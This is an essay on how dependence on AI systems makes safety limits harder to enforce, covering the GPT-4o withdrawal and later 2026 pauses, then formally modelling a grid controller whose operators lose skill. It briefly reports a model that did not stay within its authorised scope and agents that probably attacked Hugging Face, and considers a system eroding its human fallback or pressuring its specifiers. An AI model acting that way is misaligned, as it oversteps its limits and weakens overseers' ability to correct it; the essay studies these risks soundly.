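Users got their way much faster when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a model that many of them had grown fond of. On 7 August 2025, the company made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users without warning. Within three days, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to bring GPT-4o back. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that he called it a mistake to suddenly remove models that people depended on in their work.

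The withdrawal was a product decision rather than the enforcement of a safety limit, so OpenAI had no danger to weigh against the complaints and gave up little by reversing it. A regulator with evidence of serious harm would have had a much stronger reason to hold out. Platformer argues that companies should give several months' notice before they shut a model off, unless there is a risk of catastrophic harm.

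In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied the protest through 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August. Two researchers read and coded every post. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13 per cent described practical dependence, for example in creative work built around the model. These figures include the 6 per cent that expressed both, so roughly two-thirds of the posts expressed neither.

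The posts came from only 381 accounts, about four posts each, and people who join a campaign are unlikely to be typical of ChatGPT's users. They also write for an audience and may exaggerate. The study can therefore show what kinds of loss people described, but not how common they were. Its findings are still consistent with Sourbut's expectation that emotional attachment would be an early source of resistance to unplugging AI.

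A fallback is also harder to provide for users who are attached to a model. Someone who used GPT-4o for work could rebuild their prompts for another model, given time, but many attached users did not see any other model as a substitute. One wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Lai argues that because such users saw their companion as inseparable from the model, they could not take it to a rival service and could only put pressure on OpenAI.

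Some of the anger was about having no say. Among posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 28 per cent also protested by appealing to users' rights, compared with 15 per cent of the others. The difference came almost entirely from 31 posts that used strong words for coercion, such as "forced" or "imposed". About half of these appealed to rights. Lai treats this result as only suggestive. People who complain of being forced are likely to talk about rights anyway, so the two measures partly overlap. But if the pattern is real, specifiers could reduce the backlash to a withdrawal by changing how they carry it out, even if people depend on the system just as much.

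OpenAI handled the second withdrawal differently, announcing on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February but keep it available for the time being to developers building on its models. OpenAI (2026) said it had restored the model because some paying users needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It had since given newer models more personality, better support for creative work and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. The company said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring it would let it concentrate on the models most people used.

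It looks as though the company built a fallback before trying again. However, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in August 2025, so 0.1 per cent could still mean hundreds of thousands of people, and a count of users does not measure how much each of them would lose. People might also have come to prefer the newer models without the company having planned for a withdrawal, or the most devoted users might have left by then.

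Advance notice alone may have made some difference. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it would shut off three Claude 3 models two months later. About 200 people held a mock funeral in San Francisco, but Platformer reports no comparable retreat by the company. The two groups of users may have differed in size and in what they wanted, so the comparison does not establish that the warning made the difference.

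### Limits on models that nobody relies on yet

In 2026 AI companies also held back some of their newest models, which counts against the idea that commercial success leaves them unable to enforce limits. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

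One explanation is that limits are easier to enforce on models that nobody relies on yet. No customer had built anything around GPT-6.1 Astra, so when OpenAI held it back, customers needed no fallback and could keep using what they already had. OpenAI lost time and future sales, but dependence on the model, in the sense used for the grid, was zero.

The companies may also have paused because they expected more harm from continuing, even if the cost of pausing had not fallen. OpenAI paused training in August after discovering that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

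Claude Fable 5 is a slightly better test because it was already on the market. Anthropic released it to the public on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a related model for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. On 12 June the US Department of Commerce ordered the company to keep both models from all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. Anthropic switched them off for every customer, perhaps because it had no quick way to check who its users were. The department lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access.

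Harris and Cho give no reason for the order. A security motive seems likely, since Anthropic had restricted an earlier Mythos model for being so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Harris and Cho also do not estimate how much the suspension harmed users. The harm was probably modest for most users, because they had used Fable 5 for only three days and could return to the models they had used the week before.

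This fits the explanation, but not as strongly as it might seem. The Commerce Department did not have to bear the users' losses, so it might have issued the same order a year after launch, when businesses had built products on the model. Anthropic was switching off a service that it ran itself, while the Pentagon had to remove a model from many classified systems and replace it, so the 18 days and the seven months the Pentagon needed are not directly comparable.

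Competition can make safety limits harder to enforce even on models without users. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing increasingly dangerous models, Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the unconditional promise. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

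The promise covered models still in development, so no customer's dependence was at stake. The pressure came from competitors, who could overtake Anthropic while it waited. Like dependence, this pressure can make a limit harder to enforce without changing anyone's view of the danger. But a fallback would not relieve it. Anthropic would need a larger lead, or competitors who agreed to pause as well.

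Anthropic's pause a few months later is consistent with this. It lasted several weeks and covered only some training, and the company could decide when to resume. An open-ended promise to stop everything could have set the company back far more.

### Other motives

Each of these decisions has an explanation that does not involve dependence.

| Decision | Who relied on the system | Who decided | What else could explain it |
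|---|---|---|---|
| Claude leaves the Pentagon only after seven months | Military staff and contractors | Defense Department | Slow security approvals, a war, and hopes of a settlement |
| GPT-4o returns within days | Some ChatGPT users, for work or company | OpenAI | Restoring it was cheap, and paying customers were angry |
| GPT-4o retires for good | 0.1 per cent of users each day | OpenAI | The newer models had improved |
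| GPT-6.1 Astra stays unreleased | No customers | OpenAI | Worrying test results |
| Fable 5 goes offline for 18 days | Customers of three days' standing | Commerce Department, then Anthropic | A legal order |
| The unconditional pause promise disappears | No customers | Anthropic | Competition |

To isolate the effect of dependence, we would need to compare two organisations that used the same system, faced the same order and differed only in what they could use instead. Lockheed Martin and the Pentagon come closest, but they also used Claude for different things, and Lockheed gave only a forecast.

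None of the cases shows an AI system seeking dependence. Claude reached the Pentagon's networks because Anthropic sold it, officials approved it and staff liked it. Training on users' approval may have favoured the warmth that people missed in GPT-4o, but that would be a result of selection, not of the model seeking dependence. Lai studied users' public posts, not their conversations with GPT-4o, so the study can't show whether the model encouraged them to rely on it.

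The cases are also a biased sample, because they are decisions that somebody announced or a journalist discovered. When the specifiers on the grid let the system run in year three, they cancel nothing and issue no order, and customers notice no change. If a real safety board had quietly decided last year that a limit was too disruptive to enforce, there would probably be no news story about it. The lack of a documented case in which dependence kept a safety limit from being enforced is therefore weak evidence that this has never happened.

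## Modelling dependence and the specifiers' response in a world model

A decision to stop enforcing a limit can be as hard to detect in a proof as in the news. Suppose the specifiers on the invented grid review the approval rule at the end of year three, find that they can no longer sustain the burden of enforcing it, and drop it. Every guarantee, whether made before or after the review, is valid when it is made.

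### Two gaps in the guarantee

Under the definition by Dalrymple and colleagues, modellers can leave the number of trained operators out of the world model if the specification concerns only voltage and approvals. A stronger guarantee would not correct this omission. Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to world modelling from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would provide, and the top level has no world model, because the proof holds in every possible world. The approval rule comes close to this level, since the verifier only has to compare approvals with commands. The most secure proof in the example therefore contains the least about the people in the control room. Monitoring would not reveal the omission either, because operators can retire without producing any observation that conflicts with a model of voltages.

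The other gap concerns changes to the specification. Formally, a guaranteed-safe AI system is a tuple

⟨π, m, ψ, V⟩

where π is the system's policy (its rule for choosing actions, given what it has observed), m is the world model, ψ is the specification and V is a verifier for that specification. The specification gives each combination of policy and world model a value between 0 and 1, and the guarantee holds if the verifier finds that this value lies in a permissible range. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow several specifications at once, but only because people may be unsure which one is right. Nothing in the tuple represents people changing the specification later.

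When the specifiers drop the approval rule, they replace ψ with a weaker specification, and engineers prove that the system meets the new one. An auditor would find a valid proof and no violation both before and after the change. Deploying the system for fixed periods does not prevent this, because at each renewal the verifier checks the system against the specification in force at the time.

Specifiers can close both gaps within the framework. If they mention the fallback in the specification, the modellers must include it under the definition. The modellers can also make the limit in force part of the state of the world, so that the model describes how the limit might change.

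### A model with two variables

The smallest model of the grid that includes dependence has two state variables, the number of trained operators and the limit in force. The way the AI system shares the work determines how the number of operators changes each year, and the specifiers choose the limit at each review.

Suppose that under full automation the region loses 45 per cent of its remaining trained operators a year, because they retire, resign or fall out of practice. If the system leaves them a fifth of the shifts, the region loses 10 per cent a year. With n(t) for the number of operators in year t,

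full automation: n(t + 1) = 0.55 × n(t)

a fifth of the shifts: n(t + 1) = 0.90 × n(t)

| Illustrative number of trained operators | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | 40 | 22 | 12 | 7 |
| Operators keep a fifth of the shifts | 40 | 36 | 32 | 29 |

The model then assigns a cost to each number of operators. For example, a four-week suspension costs $90m with 7 operators and a little over $20m with 29. Under full automation, more than half of the three-year loss happens in the first year, so a first review at the end of year three comes late.

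A proof doesn't need an exact figure for the annual loss, and nobody could defend one of exactly 10 per cent. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply to sceptics from a co-author of the 2024 framework, recommends "sound overapproximation", in which modellers make a claim loose enough to be true. If they can defend only a range, say from 5 to 15 per cent, they include every rate in that range. The model then predicts that between 24 and 35 operators will be left after three years, so the verifier can rely on at least 24. The disadvantage is that a system that would really have preserved 29 is credited with only 24.

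In this model, operators disappear at a rate that depends only on how the system shares the work. Real people also decide how much to hand over, and they may hand over more as their skills decline.

### A fuller model of skill and delegation

Park and colleagues tried to capture this feedback. In their model, H is human capability, from 0 (none) to 1 (full), and D is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI:

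dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD(1 − D)D̄

The first equation describes how people's skill changes as they learn and forget. People learn at a rate α, but only from the tasks they still do themselves. Learning is slow for beginners and near mastery, and the small constant ε (0.01) lets someone with no skill start learning again. People forget at a rate β, in proportion to both how much they know and how much they delegate.

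In the second equation, K is the AI's capability. People delegate more when K exceeds H, and γ measures how strongly they respond. They also copy one another. D̄ is the average delegation in the population, and δ is the strength of social pressure.

When K is below 1, the equations have two stable states. People either keep their full capability and delegate nothing, or lose it and delegate everything. A population moves towards one state or the other depending on which side of the boundary between them it starts. When K reaches 1, the independent state stops being stable, and dependence is the only stable state left.

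Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people with random variation, 50 times for each value of K. Average capability stayed above 0.8 when K was below 0.8, but it fell to 0.59 at K = 0.85 and to 0.16 at K = 0.90. They conclude that capability collapses at a critical threshold of about 0.85.

The equations lose their independent state only at K = 1, so the lower threshold has to come from the simulation. Park and colleagues attribute it to random fluctuations that push people across the boundary. The starting point probably matters too, because everyone in the simulation begins with a capability of about 0.8, and an AI with K = 0.85 is already better than most of them. When the researchers started the equations at a capability of 0.95, with people delegating 2 per cent of their tasks, capability stayed near 1 for every K below 1. The threshold of 0.85 may therefore be wrong for a control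 room full of experienced operators.

They also tested a rule that people must do some tasks without AI. At K = 0.9, capability settled at 0.159 without the rule and at 0.305 when people did 20 per cent of their tasks unaided. That is a 92 per cent improvement, but it is still less than a third of full capability, although they claim in the paper's introduction that this much practice preserves most of it. In the simulation, people had to do 40 per cent of their tasks unaided to finish above half of full capability. The result is much better in the invented grid, where working a fifth of shifts without AI keeps 29 of 40 operators trained. The two results are not directly comparable, because the grid model counts trained people after three years and the simulation averages skill after about 200 steps of no fixed length.

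Park and colleagues describe the dependent state as practically irreversible. By their estimate, a population with no capability would need about 2,000 units of time to get back to one half, even if it gave up AI completely. This seems too high by a factor of about 20. The estimate appears to rest on the very slow rate at which learning begins, but in their equation learning speeds up as capability returns. With D = 0 and their own values (α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01), the equation gives

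t = ln[(0.5 + ε) / 0.5ε] ÷ [α(1 + ε)] ≈ 92

In a separate test in the same paper, recovery takes about 78 time units. Full delegation halves capability in about 23 units at the simulation's forgetting rate of 0.03, so recovery is slow but possible. This matters to specifiers because they can enforce a limit again after rebuilding a fallback, but if nobody could rebuild it, they could never enforce the limit again.

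### Where the numbers come from

To estimate the forgetting rate, Park and colleagues used a single observed decline from each of several fields:

β = −ln(1 − decline) / t

The students who practised with GPT-4 scored 17 per cent lower after four sessions, which gives a forgetting rate of 0.047 per session. The Polish colonoscopy study gives 0.02 per week, from a relative fall of 21 per cent over 12 weeks. Each fit estimates one unknown from one observation, so the curve would match the data even if the model were wrong. Park and colleagues acknowledge that such fits have no degrees of freedom. The formula is also plain exponential decay, without the learning term or the delegation equation, so even a perfect fit would not support the two stable states. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial, which found no lasting decline, would put the forgetting rate close to zero.

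Some of the observations do not measure skill directly. Park and colleagues treat the airline pilots' 38 per cent failure rate as a 38 per cent loss of capability, but if many pilots had been just above the pass mark, a slight loss of skill would have been enough to fail them. For navigation, the researchers take a correlation of −0.68 between GPS use and spatial memory to be consistent with a 30 per cent decline. But a correlation measures how closely two things vary together, and gives little information about how much either changed.

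Their most substantial test uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international comparison of school pupils. With three parameters shared by all countries, the model accounts for about 95 per cent of the variation in 102 scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. Rival models fit slightly better but need 16 or 30 parameters. The researchers take delegation from data, using internet adoption as a proxy, and do not use their second equation. The test therefore cannot show that declining skill leads people to delegate more. Many other things changed in schools over those two decades, and Park and colleagues accept that they have not established a cause.

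The threshold would be of little practical use even if it were right. Park and colleagues estimate K by dividing an AI model's scores on four tests by those of human experts. GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023, and every later model they list scores at least 0.94. A regulator can't use a threshold that frontier models passed years ago to decide which of today's systems needs a practice rule, and test scores are weak evidence of how well a model can balance a grid. Park and colleagues call the threshold a "model-derived hypothesis". Grid modellers could borrow the form of the equations, but they would have to measure the rates in real control rooms.

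### Three ways to model the specifiers

Even with good figures for the operators, the model needs a way to handle the specifiers' choice of limit. It can assign probabilities to the possible choices, list them without probabilities, or leave the choice open and calculate only the cost the specifiers face. The table applies each approach to the two versions of the grid in year three.

| Illustrative treatment | Question for the verifier | Full automation | A fifth of the shifts |
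|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities learned from data | How likely are the specifiers to relax the limit? | 60 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Nondeterministic model | Could they ever relax the limit? | Yes | Yes |
| Cost only | What would a suspension cost them? | $90m | A little over $20m |

Probabilities learned from data give the most informative answer. *FormIDEAble* (2026) applies this approach to people who work alongside autonomous machines, using a priced timed Markov decision process. In this model, each action can have several outcomes with stated probabilities, and deadlines and costs are taken into account. The probabilities represent people's responses, on the theory that people tend to act as their social group expects when they are thinking about that group. For example, a safety board whose members see themselves mainly as engineers might be slower to give up a limit than one whose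 members see themselves mainly as managers.

The data are hard to get. If a board had held 20 comparable reviews and never relaxed the rule, its record would still be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a 14 per cent chance of relaxing it at the next review. A board that meets once a year would need two decades to build that record, and its members would have changed by then.

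People's behaviour also changes as they get used to a system. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of drivers who become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get to know them, which would undermine a safety estimate based on how people drove before. Similarly, specifiers who have had ten years without incident with a grid controller may respond to a $90m bill differently from specifiers in year three. An accurate model of what makes the specifiers give way would also be a security risk, because a system could use it to pressure them.

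**A nondeterministic model** allows for everything people might do instead of guessing what they will do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using one for people because they doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and readable, which they point out would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. The verifier then has to check the specification against all the possible behaviours. This is often a sensible standard, because a proof that voltage stays safe whatever the operators do is more useful than one that assumes they behave well.

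This approach doesn't work for the specification "the specifiers never relax the limit", because no AI system can satisfy it. The model allows the specifiers to keep, tighten or relax the limit at every review, so whatever the system does, one possible outcome is that they relax it at the first review.

The argument uses no facts about the system, so a controller that deletes the operating manuals and one that keeps all 40 operators well practised both fail, as would a pocket calculator. If the modellers remove relaxation from the list, every system passes, which is equally uninformative.

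They could compromise by assuming that the specifiers never relax the limit while a suspension costs less than, say, $25m. The version of the grid with practice shifts then passes and the fully automated one fails. But the verifier only has to establish whether each system keeps the cost below $25m. It would be simpler to require that directly, without assuming that the specifiers relax the limit at a fixed cost.

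Under the cost-only treatment, the world model can still list everything the specifiers might decide about the limit, but the verifier evaluates only what enforcement would cost them. In the two-variable model, the number of operators falls at the same rate whichever limit is in force, so that cost is the same for every decision on the list.

This treatment also assigns responsibility more sensibly. The system has done nothing wrong if the specifiers drop the approval rule because new equipment has made it unnecessary, but it has made enforcement harder even if they pay $90m to enforce the rule. The treatment measures the pressure on the specifiers and leaves open whether a high cost will change their minds. The Pentagon, for example, gave up Claude despite the disruption.

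### Who decides how much to delegate

Even if the model leaves the specifiers' choice open, the number of trained operators still depends on how much work people decide to hand over. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) shows how much the result can depend on who or what determines that amount.

Their model also tracks skill and delegation, though with different equations. If people always delegate the same share p of their tasks, skill settles at a single level:

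long-run skill = (1 − p) / (1 − p + Δp)

Here Δ measures how strongly disuse erodes skill compared with how strongly practice builds it. With Δ = 2, the value Huang and Vishnoi use in their main illustrations, a person who delegates 20 per cent of tasks eventually reaches a skill of 0.67, and one who delegates 80 per cent reaches 0.11, whatever their starting skill.

That changes when people adjust how much they delegate by comparing their own results with the AI's. The model then has two stable outcomes, one with full skill and no delegation, the other with no skill and full delegation. Two people who begin with nearly the same skill can end up at opposite extremes. A more capable AI leads more people to the low-skill outcome. It also hides the problem for longer, because their work with AI may be better than it would have been without it until the effect of lost practice outweighs the AI's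 help.

Huang and Vishnoi prove these results for their equations and present them as qualitative. They do not fit the equations to data on real workers. Their agreement with Park and colleagues does not confirm the results, because the two models make such similar assumptions that they could easily agree even if both were wrong. Both assume that practice builds skill, that disuse erodes it and that people delegate more when the AI does better.

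For the grid, a constant loss of 10 per cent a year is a reasonable assumption if the company's licence guarantees operators a fifth of the shifts, but much less so if the company can cut those shifts whenever the controller outperforms the operators. As the operators get weaker, each practice shift costs more, so the company has more reason to cancel the next one. In that case, a model with fixed delegation would overestimate the number of operators and underestimate the cost.

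The modellers could list all the company's possible choices without probabilities, but one of those choices is to send nobody to any practice shift, and then, as before, no controller can keep the operators trained. So the modellers have to assume something about the company, for instance that it staffs every shift the system leaves free. The guarantee holds only while that assumption is true, but an inspector can check the assumption against the rota.

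### Can such a model support a proof?

Many critics doubt that formal guarantees can hold in the physical world, let alone for a company's staffing decisions. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that proofs about the world apply at best to simplified and uncertain representations of it. He gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers had guarantees about the onboard software but not about the landing. A proof about the grid's practice shifts could likewise be valid without showing that the operators can run the grid.

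Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a related objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He thinks the three-part framework only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather people worked directly on what could go wrong.

*AI and World Models* (2026) argues that a world model must include human society, because the unforeseen consequences of AI affect people's social lives as much as the physical world. This is a good reason to want such a model, but it does not make one possible, so the advocates and the critics could both be right.

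Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model should include uncertainty about itself, so that the guarantee weakens as the model becomes less reliable. Applied to the grid, their calculation suggests that a horizon of several years is a smaller obstacle than it sounds. If a model moves in yearly steps and has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong in each, a three-year guarantee relative to it holds in the real world with a probability of at least 0.95³, or about 86 per cent. Justifying the 5 per cent is harder, because nobody has long records of control rooms run by AI. The estimate of the model's error would therefore be as much a guess as the model itself.

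They also point out that in the most worrying scenarios, AI systems carry out complicated plans reliably. If an AI system can predict the world that well, they argue, people should be able to build accurate enough models of the world too. This argument has some force if a system wears down its fallback on purpose, because the system would have to foresee the effect, but much less if the damage is a side effect, which requires no foresight.

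*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, the co-author's reply, is more modest about where the approach works, recommending it for fields with a solid scientific basis, such as electricity grids. It considers the approach less suitable where the outcome depends on what individuals do, unless there are enough of them for their differences to average out. A grid controller's effect on its fallback depends on both the flow of power, which engineers understand very well, and the behaviour of individual operators. The control room has only 40 operators, so three unexpected resignations would make a visible difference. The modellers would have to widen their range to allow for such events, and a very wide range may leave nothing useful to prove.

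The same reply defends guarantees that cover only short periods. One design it describes, the black-box simplex architecture, pairs an advanced controller with a simpler, more cautious one. The verifier only has to show that, a couple of steps from now, the cautious controller could still bring the system back to safety. If it can't, the cautious controller takes over at once.

This suits voltage, which can become dangerous in seconds, but dependence builds up too slowly for it. A region that loses 45 per cent of its operators a year loses only about 4.5 per cent in four weeks, or roughly 2 of the first 40, so a check on each four-week period might never detect a change large enough to justify stopping. The operators are also the cautious controller during a long suspension. If the verifier treated their ability as constant, it would keep certifying that they could rescue the grid after most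 of them had left.

A 2026 blog post by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, illustrates how uncertain such results can be. It models a larger social question, whether people will keep control over AI systems that help to build their successors. On its central estimates, about 25 per cent of the AI work ends up "uncooperative", meaning that it makes later systems harder to oversee. The researchers treat anything above 10 per cent as high risk, but the result falls just below that threshold if they halve one uncertain rate, at which cooperative work accidentally produces uncooperative systems. They therefore use the model to find out which unknowns matter most and warn against reading it as a forecast.

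EleutherAI measures AI labour by how much progress would slow without it. If AI and human labour are equal, for example, removing the AI cuts progress by about half. This captures the loss of the AI's work, but the model keeps human labour constant, which implies that people would be just as capable after years of relying on AI.

The cost-only model of the grid needs far less than this, because it does not have to predict what a safety board will decide or how society will respond to AI. The company can also correct the operator figures every year by counting operators. But the count is only as reliable as the test for whom to include. An operator who has a valid certificate but hasn't balanced the grid for two years would still be one of the 29.

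## Which formal property would count as a violation

Once the world model includes the operators and the cost of a suspension, the specifiers can write a limit on dependence into the specification. The same grid can pass under one version of the limit and fail under another. Dalrymple and colleagues leave the choice of version open. In their framework, a specification may use probabilities, questions about what would have happened otherwise, or comparisons between whole sets of possible histories. They note that a reward function, the kind of score developers often use to train AI systems, typically cannot express such properties.

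Five candidate properties are worth testing on two versions of the invented grid. Under full automation, 7 trained operators are left in year three, and a four-week suspension costs $90m. Under retained practice, the operators keep a fifth of the shifts, 29 of them are left in year three, and the same suspension would cost a little over $20m. If the company also held regular drills in which the operators ran the whole grid by hand, the changeover would go more smoothly and the cost would fall to $15m. These figures are illustrative, as are all the limits and probabilities that follow.

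### A floor on the fallback

The simplest candidate is a minimum number of trained operators, say 20. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about how things change over time, the symbol □ means "always". With n for the number of operators, the property is

□ (n ≥ 20)

The verifier has to check it against every course of events that the world model allows. Full automation breaks the floor in year two, with 12 operators. Retained practice loses 10 per cent a year, which leaves 24 operators in year five, 21 in year six and 19 in year seven. Taken literally, "always" therefore fails both versions. But the specifiers may ask for a proof that covers only five years:

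□≤5 (n ≥ 20)

Retained practice passes this test, but the result depends on the time horizon. Over one year, even full automation passes, because 22 operators remain at the end.

A short horizon can easily miss a slow decline, but the specifiers can repeat the five-year proof every year. Under retained practice, the proofs at the start and after one year succeed. The proof attempted after two years fails because it has to cover year seven, when the breach comes. The specifiers therefore learn of the breach five years ahead, while 32 operators are still at work.

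Uncertainty about the loss rate also shortens the horizon. If the verifier has to allow for a loss of 15 per cent a year, fewer than 18 operators would remain in year five, so a proof could cover at most four years. Holding the floor indefinitely requires training new operators. Under retained practice, two a year (10 per cent of 20) would be enough if they left at the same rate as the others. Full automation would require nine a year.

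A headcount is also only a proxy for the ability to run a grid. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy can track the real concern well in normal conditions but stop tracking it once it becomes a target, a problem known as Goodhart's law. A company could meet the floor with 20 people who get just enough practice to renew their certificates. In the version of the grid where the system deletes the operating manuals, all 40 operators stay, so the company meets the floor even though a suspension costs $90m.

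### A cap on the enforcement cost

The specifiers could instead limit the cost directly. If C is what a four-week suspension would cost if they ordered it now, the property is

□ (C ≤ $20m)

In year three, full automation, at $90m, fails the test, and retained practice, at $15m, passes. The system that deletes the manuals also fails, so this test is an improvement on the floor.

Unfortunately, a system can also violate the cap just by improving its service. Suppose all 40 operators have stayed in practice. A suspension in year three costs $10m, and the $8m increase since year zero is due entirely to better service. If the cost keeps growing at that pace, it will reach $18m in year six and nearly $21m in year seven, which breaks the cap even though the control room is fully staffed and there is no dependence.

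Retained practice would break it sooner, in year five. Two more years of improvement would add over $5m to the $15m, not counting the operators who leave in the meantime. A developer could stay under the cap by making the controller worse.

Whoever writes the specification might raise the cap each year to allow for better service, but they would have to separate dependence from the value of the service. That requires a comparison with how things might otherwise have gone.

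### Recoverability

A different approach is to require that people can always take the grid back. From every state the grid can reach, the region must be able to restore manual control within four weeks, with a probability of at least 95 per cent. Dalrymple and colleagues mention probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) as a language for specifications, and it suits this one:

□ P≥0.95 (◇≤4 manual)

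Here ◇≤4 means "within the next four weeks", and "manual" is true when at least 20 trained operators are running the grid. The model evaluates the formula as if the specifiers had just ordered a suspension.

In year three, 29 operators are available immediately under retained practice, but only 7 under full automation. Full automation therefore requires at least 13 of the 33 operators who have retired, resigned or fallen out of practice to return and requalify within the four weeks. If each has a 30 per cent chance of doing so, independently of the others, the region has only a 16 per cent chance of success. If each has a 50 per cent chance, the region's chance rises to 92 per cent, and a few points more would let full automation meet the threshold. The verdict therefore depends heavily on each operator's chance of returning and requalifying, which nobody is likely to have measured. The assumption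 of independence is also doubtful, since a pay dispute could stop all of them from returning.

Recoverability is easier to satisfy than the floor because it counts people outside the control room. In year seven of retained practice, 19 operators are left and the floor is broken, but the region needs only one of 21 former operators to come back. If each has a 30 per cent chance of returning, the chance that at least one does is over 99.9 per cent. Deleting the manuals would violate recoverability if operators need them and nobody could rewrite them in four weeks.

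The property doesn't account for the expense and disruption of a suspension. The region might be able to assemble 20 operators in time by paying them enormous sums while some customers go without power. It would then satisfy the property, but the specifiers would still have strong reasons not to order the suspension.

### A cap on the increase over a baseline

The trouble with the plain cost cap was that it charged the system for being good. The specifiers can avoid this by comparing the system's policy, π, with a baseline policy, π₀:

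E[C under π] − E[C under π₀] ≤ $10m

E is the expected value, and the bound must hold in every year the proof covers. The baseline is the same controller under retained practice, with a year-three cost of $15m. Full automation adds $75m to that cost, so it violates the bound. The excellent system with 40 operators costs $5m less than the baseline, so it passes. It will keep passing as the service improves, because the improvement raises the baseline's cost as well as its own.

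This comparison fits the formal definition of guaranteed-safe AI. A specification there is a function of a policy and a world model, so the verifier can run the baseline policy π₀ through the same model and subtract the result, without anyone having to carry out the baseline. But because the baseline is never carried out, monitoring gives weaker protection than usual. Operators can check the model's predictions for the real grid against what happens, but not its predictions for the grid that would have existed under π₀.

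The choice of baseline can reverse the verdict.

| Illustrative baseline | Cost under the baseline ($m) | Added by full automation ($m) | Added by retained practice ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same AI, retained practice | 15 | 75, fails | 0, passes |
| No AI, 40 operators | 10 | 80, fails | 5, passes |
| A weaker AI | 60 | 30, fails | −45, passes |
| A nearly identical rival | 90 | 0, passes | −75, passes |

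If the specifiers had set the cap at $30m instead of $10m, full automation would also pass against the weaker AI.

Retained practice is also easier to test as a baseline. The rows for no AI and a weaker AI each combine two histories, since they give the cost of suspending today's system with the fallback that a different history would have left. Farquhar and colleagues study effects of this kind, which pass along some causal paths and not others. They note that in their setting experiments cannot identify these effects beyond a single step, so the effects have to be derived from the model. With retained practice, both sides of the comparison have the same AI, so there is only one difference to measure. A company with two similar regions could test it by keeping practice shifts in only one of them.

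### No influence on the specifiers' decision

All these properties concern the operators or the cost. The most direct way to protect the specifiers might be to require that the system leave their decision alone, so that the probability of each choice is nearly the same as it would have been under the baseline. For the choice to relax the approval rule, that means

| P(relax under π) − P(relax under π₀) | ≤ 0.05

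and likewise for keeping or tightening it. With the earlier probabilities of 60 per cent under full automation and 10 per cent under retained practice, full automation exceeds the bound by a wide margin.

An auditor could not find this violation in any single history of the grid. If the safety board relaxed the rule at the end of year three, the record alone would not establish a violation, because the board would have done the same in one case out of ten under the baseline. By contrast, one log entry is enough to show that the system disconnected a customer without approval.

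*A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013) defines a trace as a sequence of states and a trace property as a set of infinite traces. A system satisfies the property if all of its traces belong to the set. A *hyperproperty* is a set of sets of traces, in effect the set of allowed systems. The floor and the cost cap are trace properties, because a single bad trace violates them. Recoverability involves probabilities, so evaluating it requires many possible traces, all from one policy. The baseline cap and the no-influence property compare the traces of two policies.

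Hyperproperties come from computer security. The standard example is noninterference, which *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) describes as requiring that users with low clearance see the same outputs as they would if users with high clearance had entered nothing. Randomness makes this harder to check. *HyperPCTL* (Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour, 2018) gives the example of a program in which two processes race to write the final output. One writes 1 immediately. The other counts down from a secret number and then writes 2, so the larger the secret, the more likely it is that 2 comes last. A single output reveals very little, but someone who runs the program many times can estimate the secret from the frequencies. PCTL cannot express the requirement that the frequencies stay the same, because it cannot relate probabilities in separate executions, so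 the paper extends it to do this. Pressure on a safety board is similar, because its influence appears only in how often boards give way.

*Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes* (Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and Torfah, 2020) provides a close template. Two robots share a warehouse, and the designers want the first robot's chance of reaching its goal to depend very little on what the second does. The formula keeps the first robot's moves the same, varies the second robot's plan, and requires the first robot's chance of success to differ by at most ε between the two cases. In the grid example, the board replaces the first robot and the AI system replaces the second.

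The robots' designers want the bound to hold for every plan of the first robot. The equivalent for the grid, a bound that holds however the board responds to what it sees, would be far too strict, although the modellers would not have to predict the board. One possible board relaxes the rule exactly when it sees something much more likely under π than under π₀. To satisfy the bound for that board too, the system would have to ensure that the board sees almost the same things under both policies, so in effect it could do nothing noticeable that the baseline would not have done.

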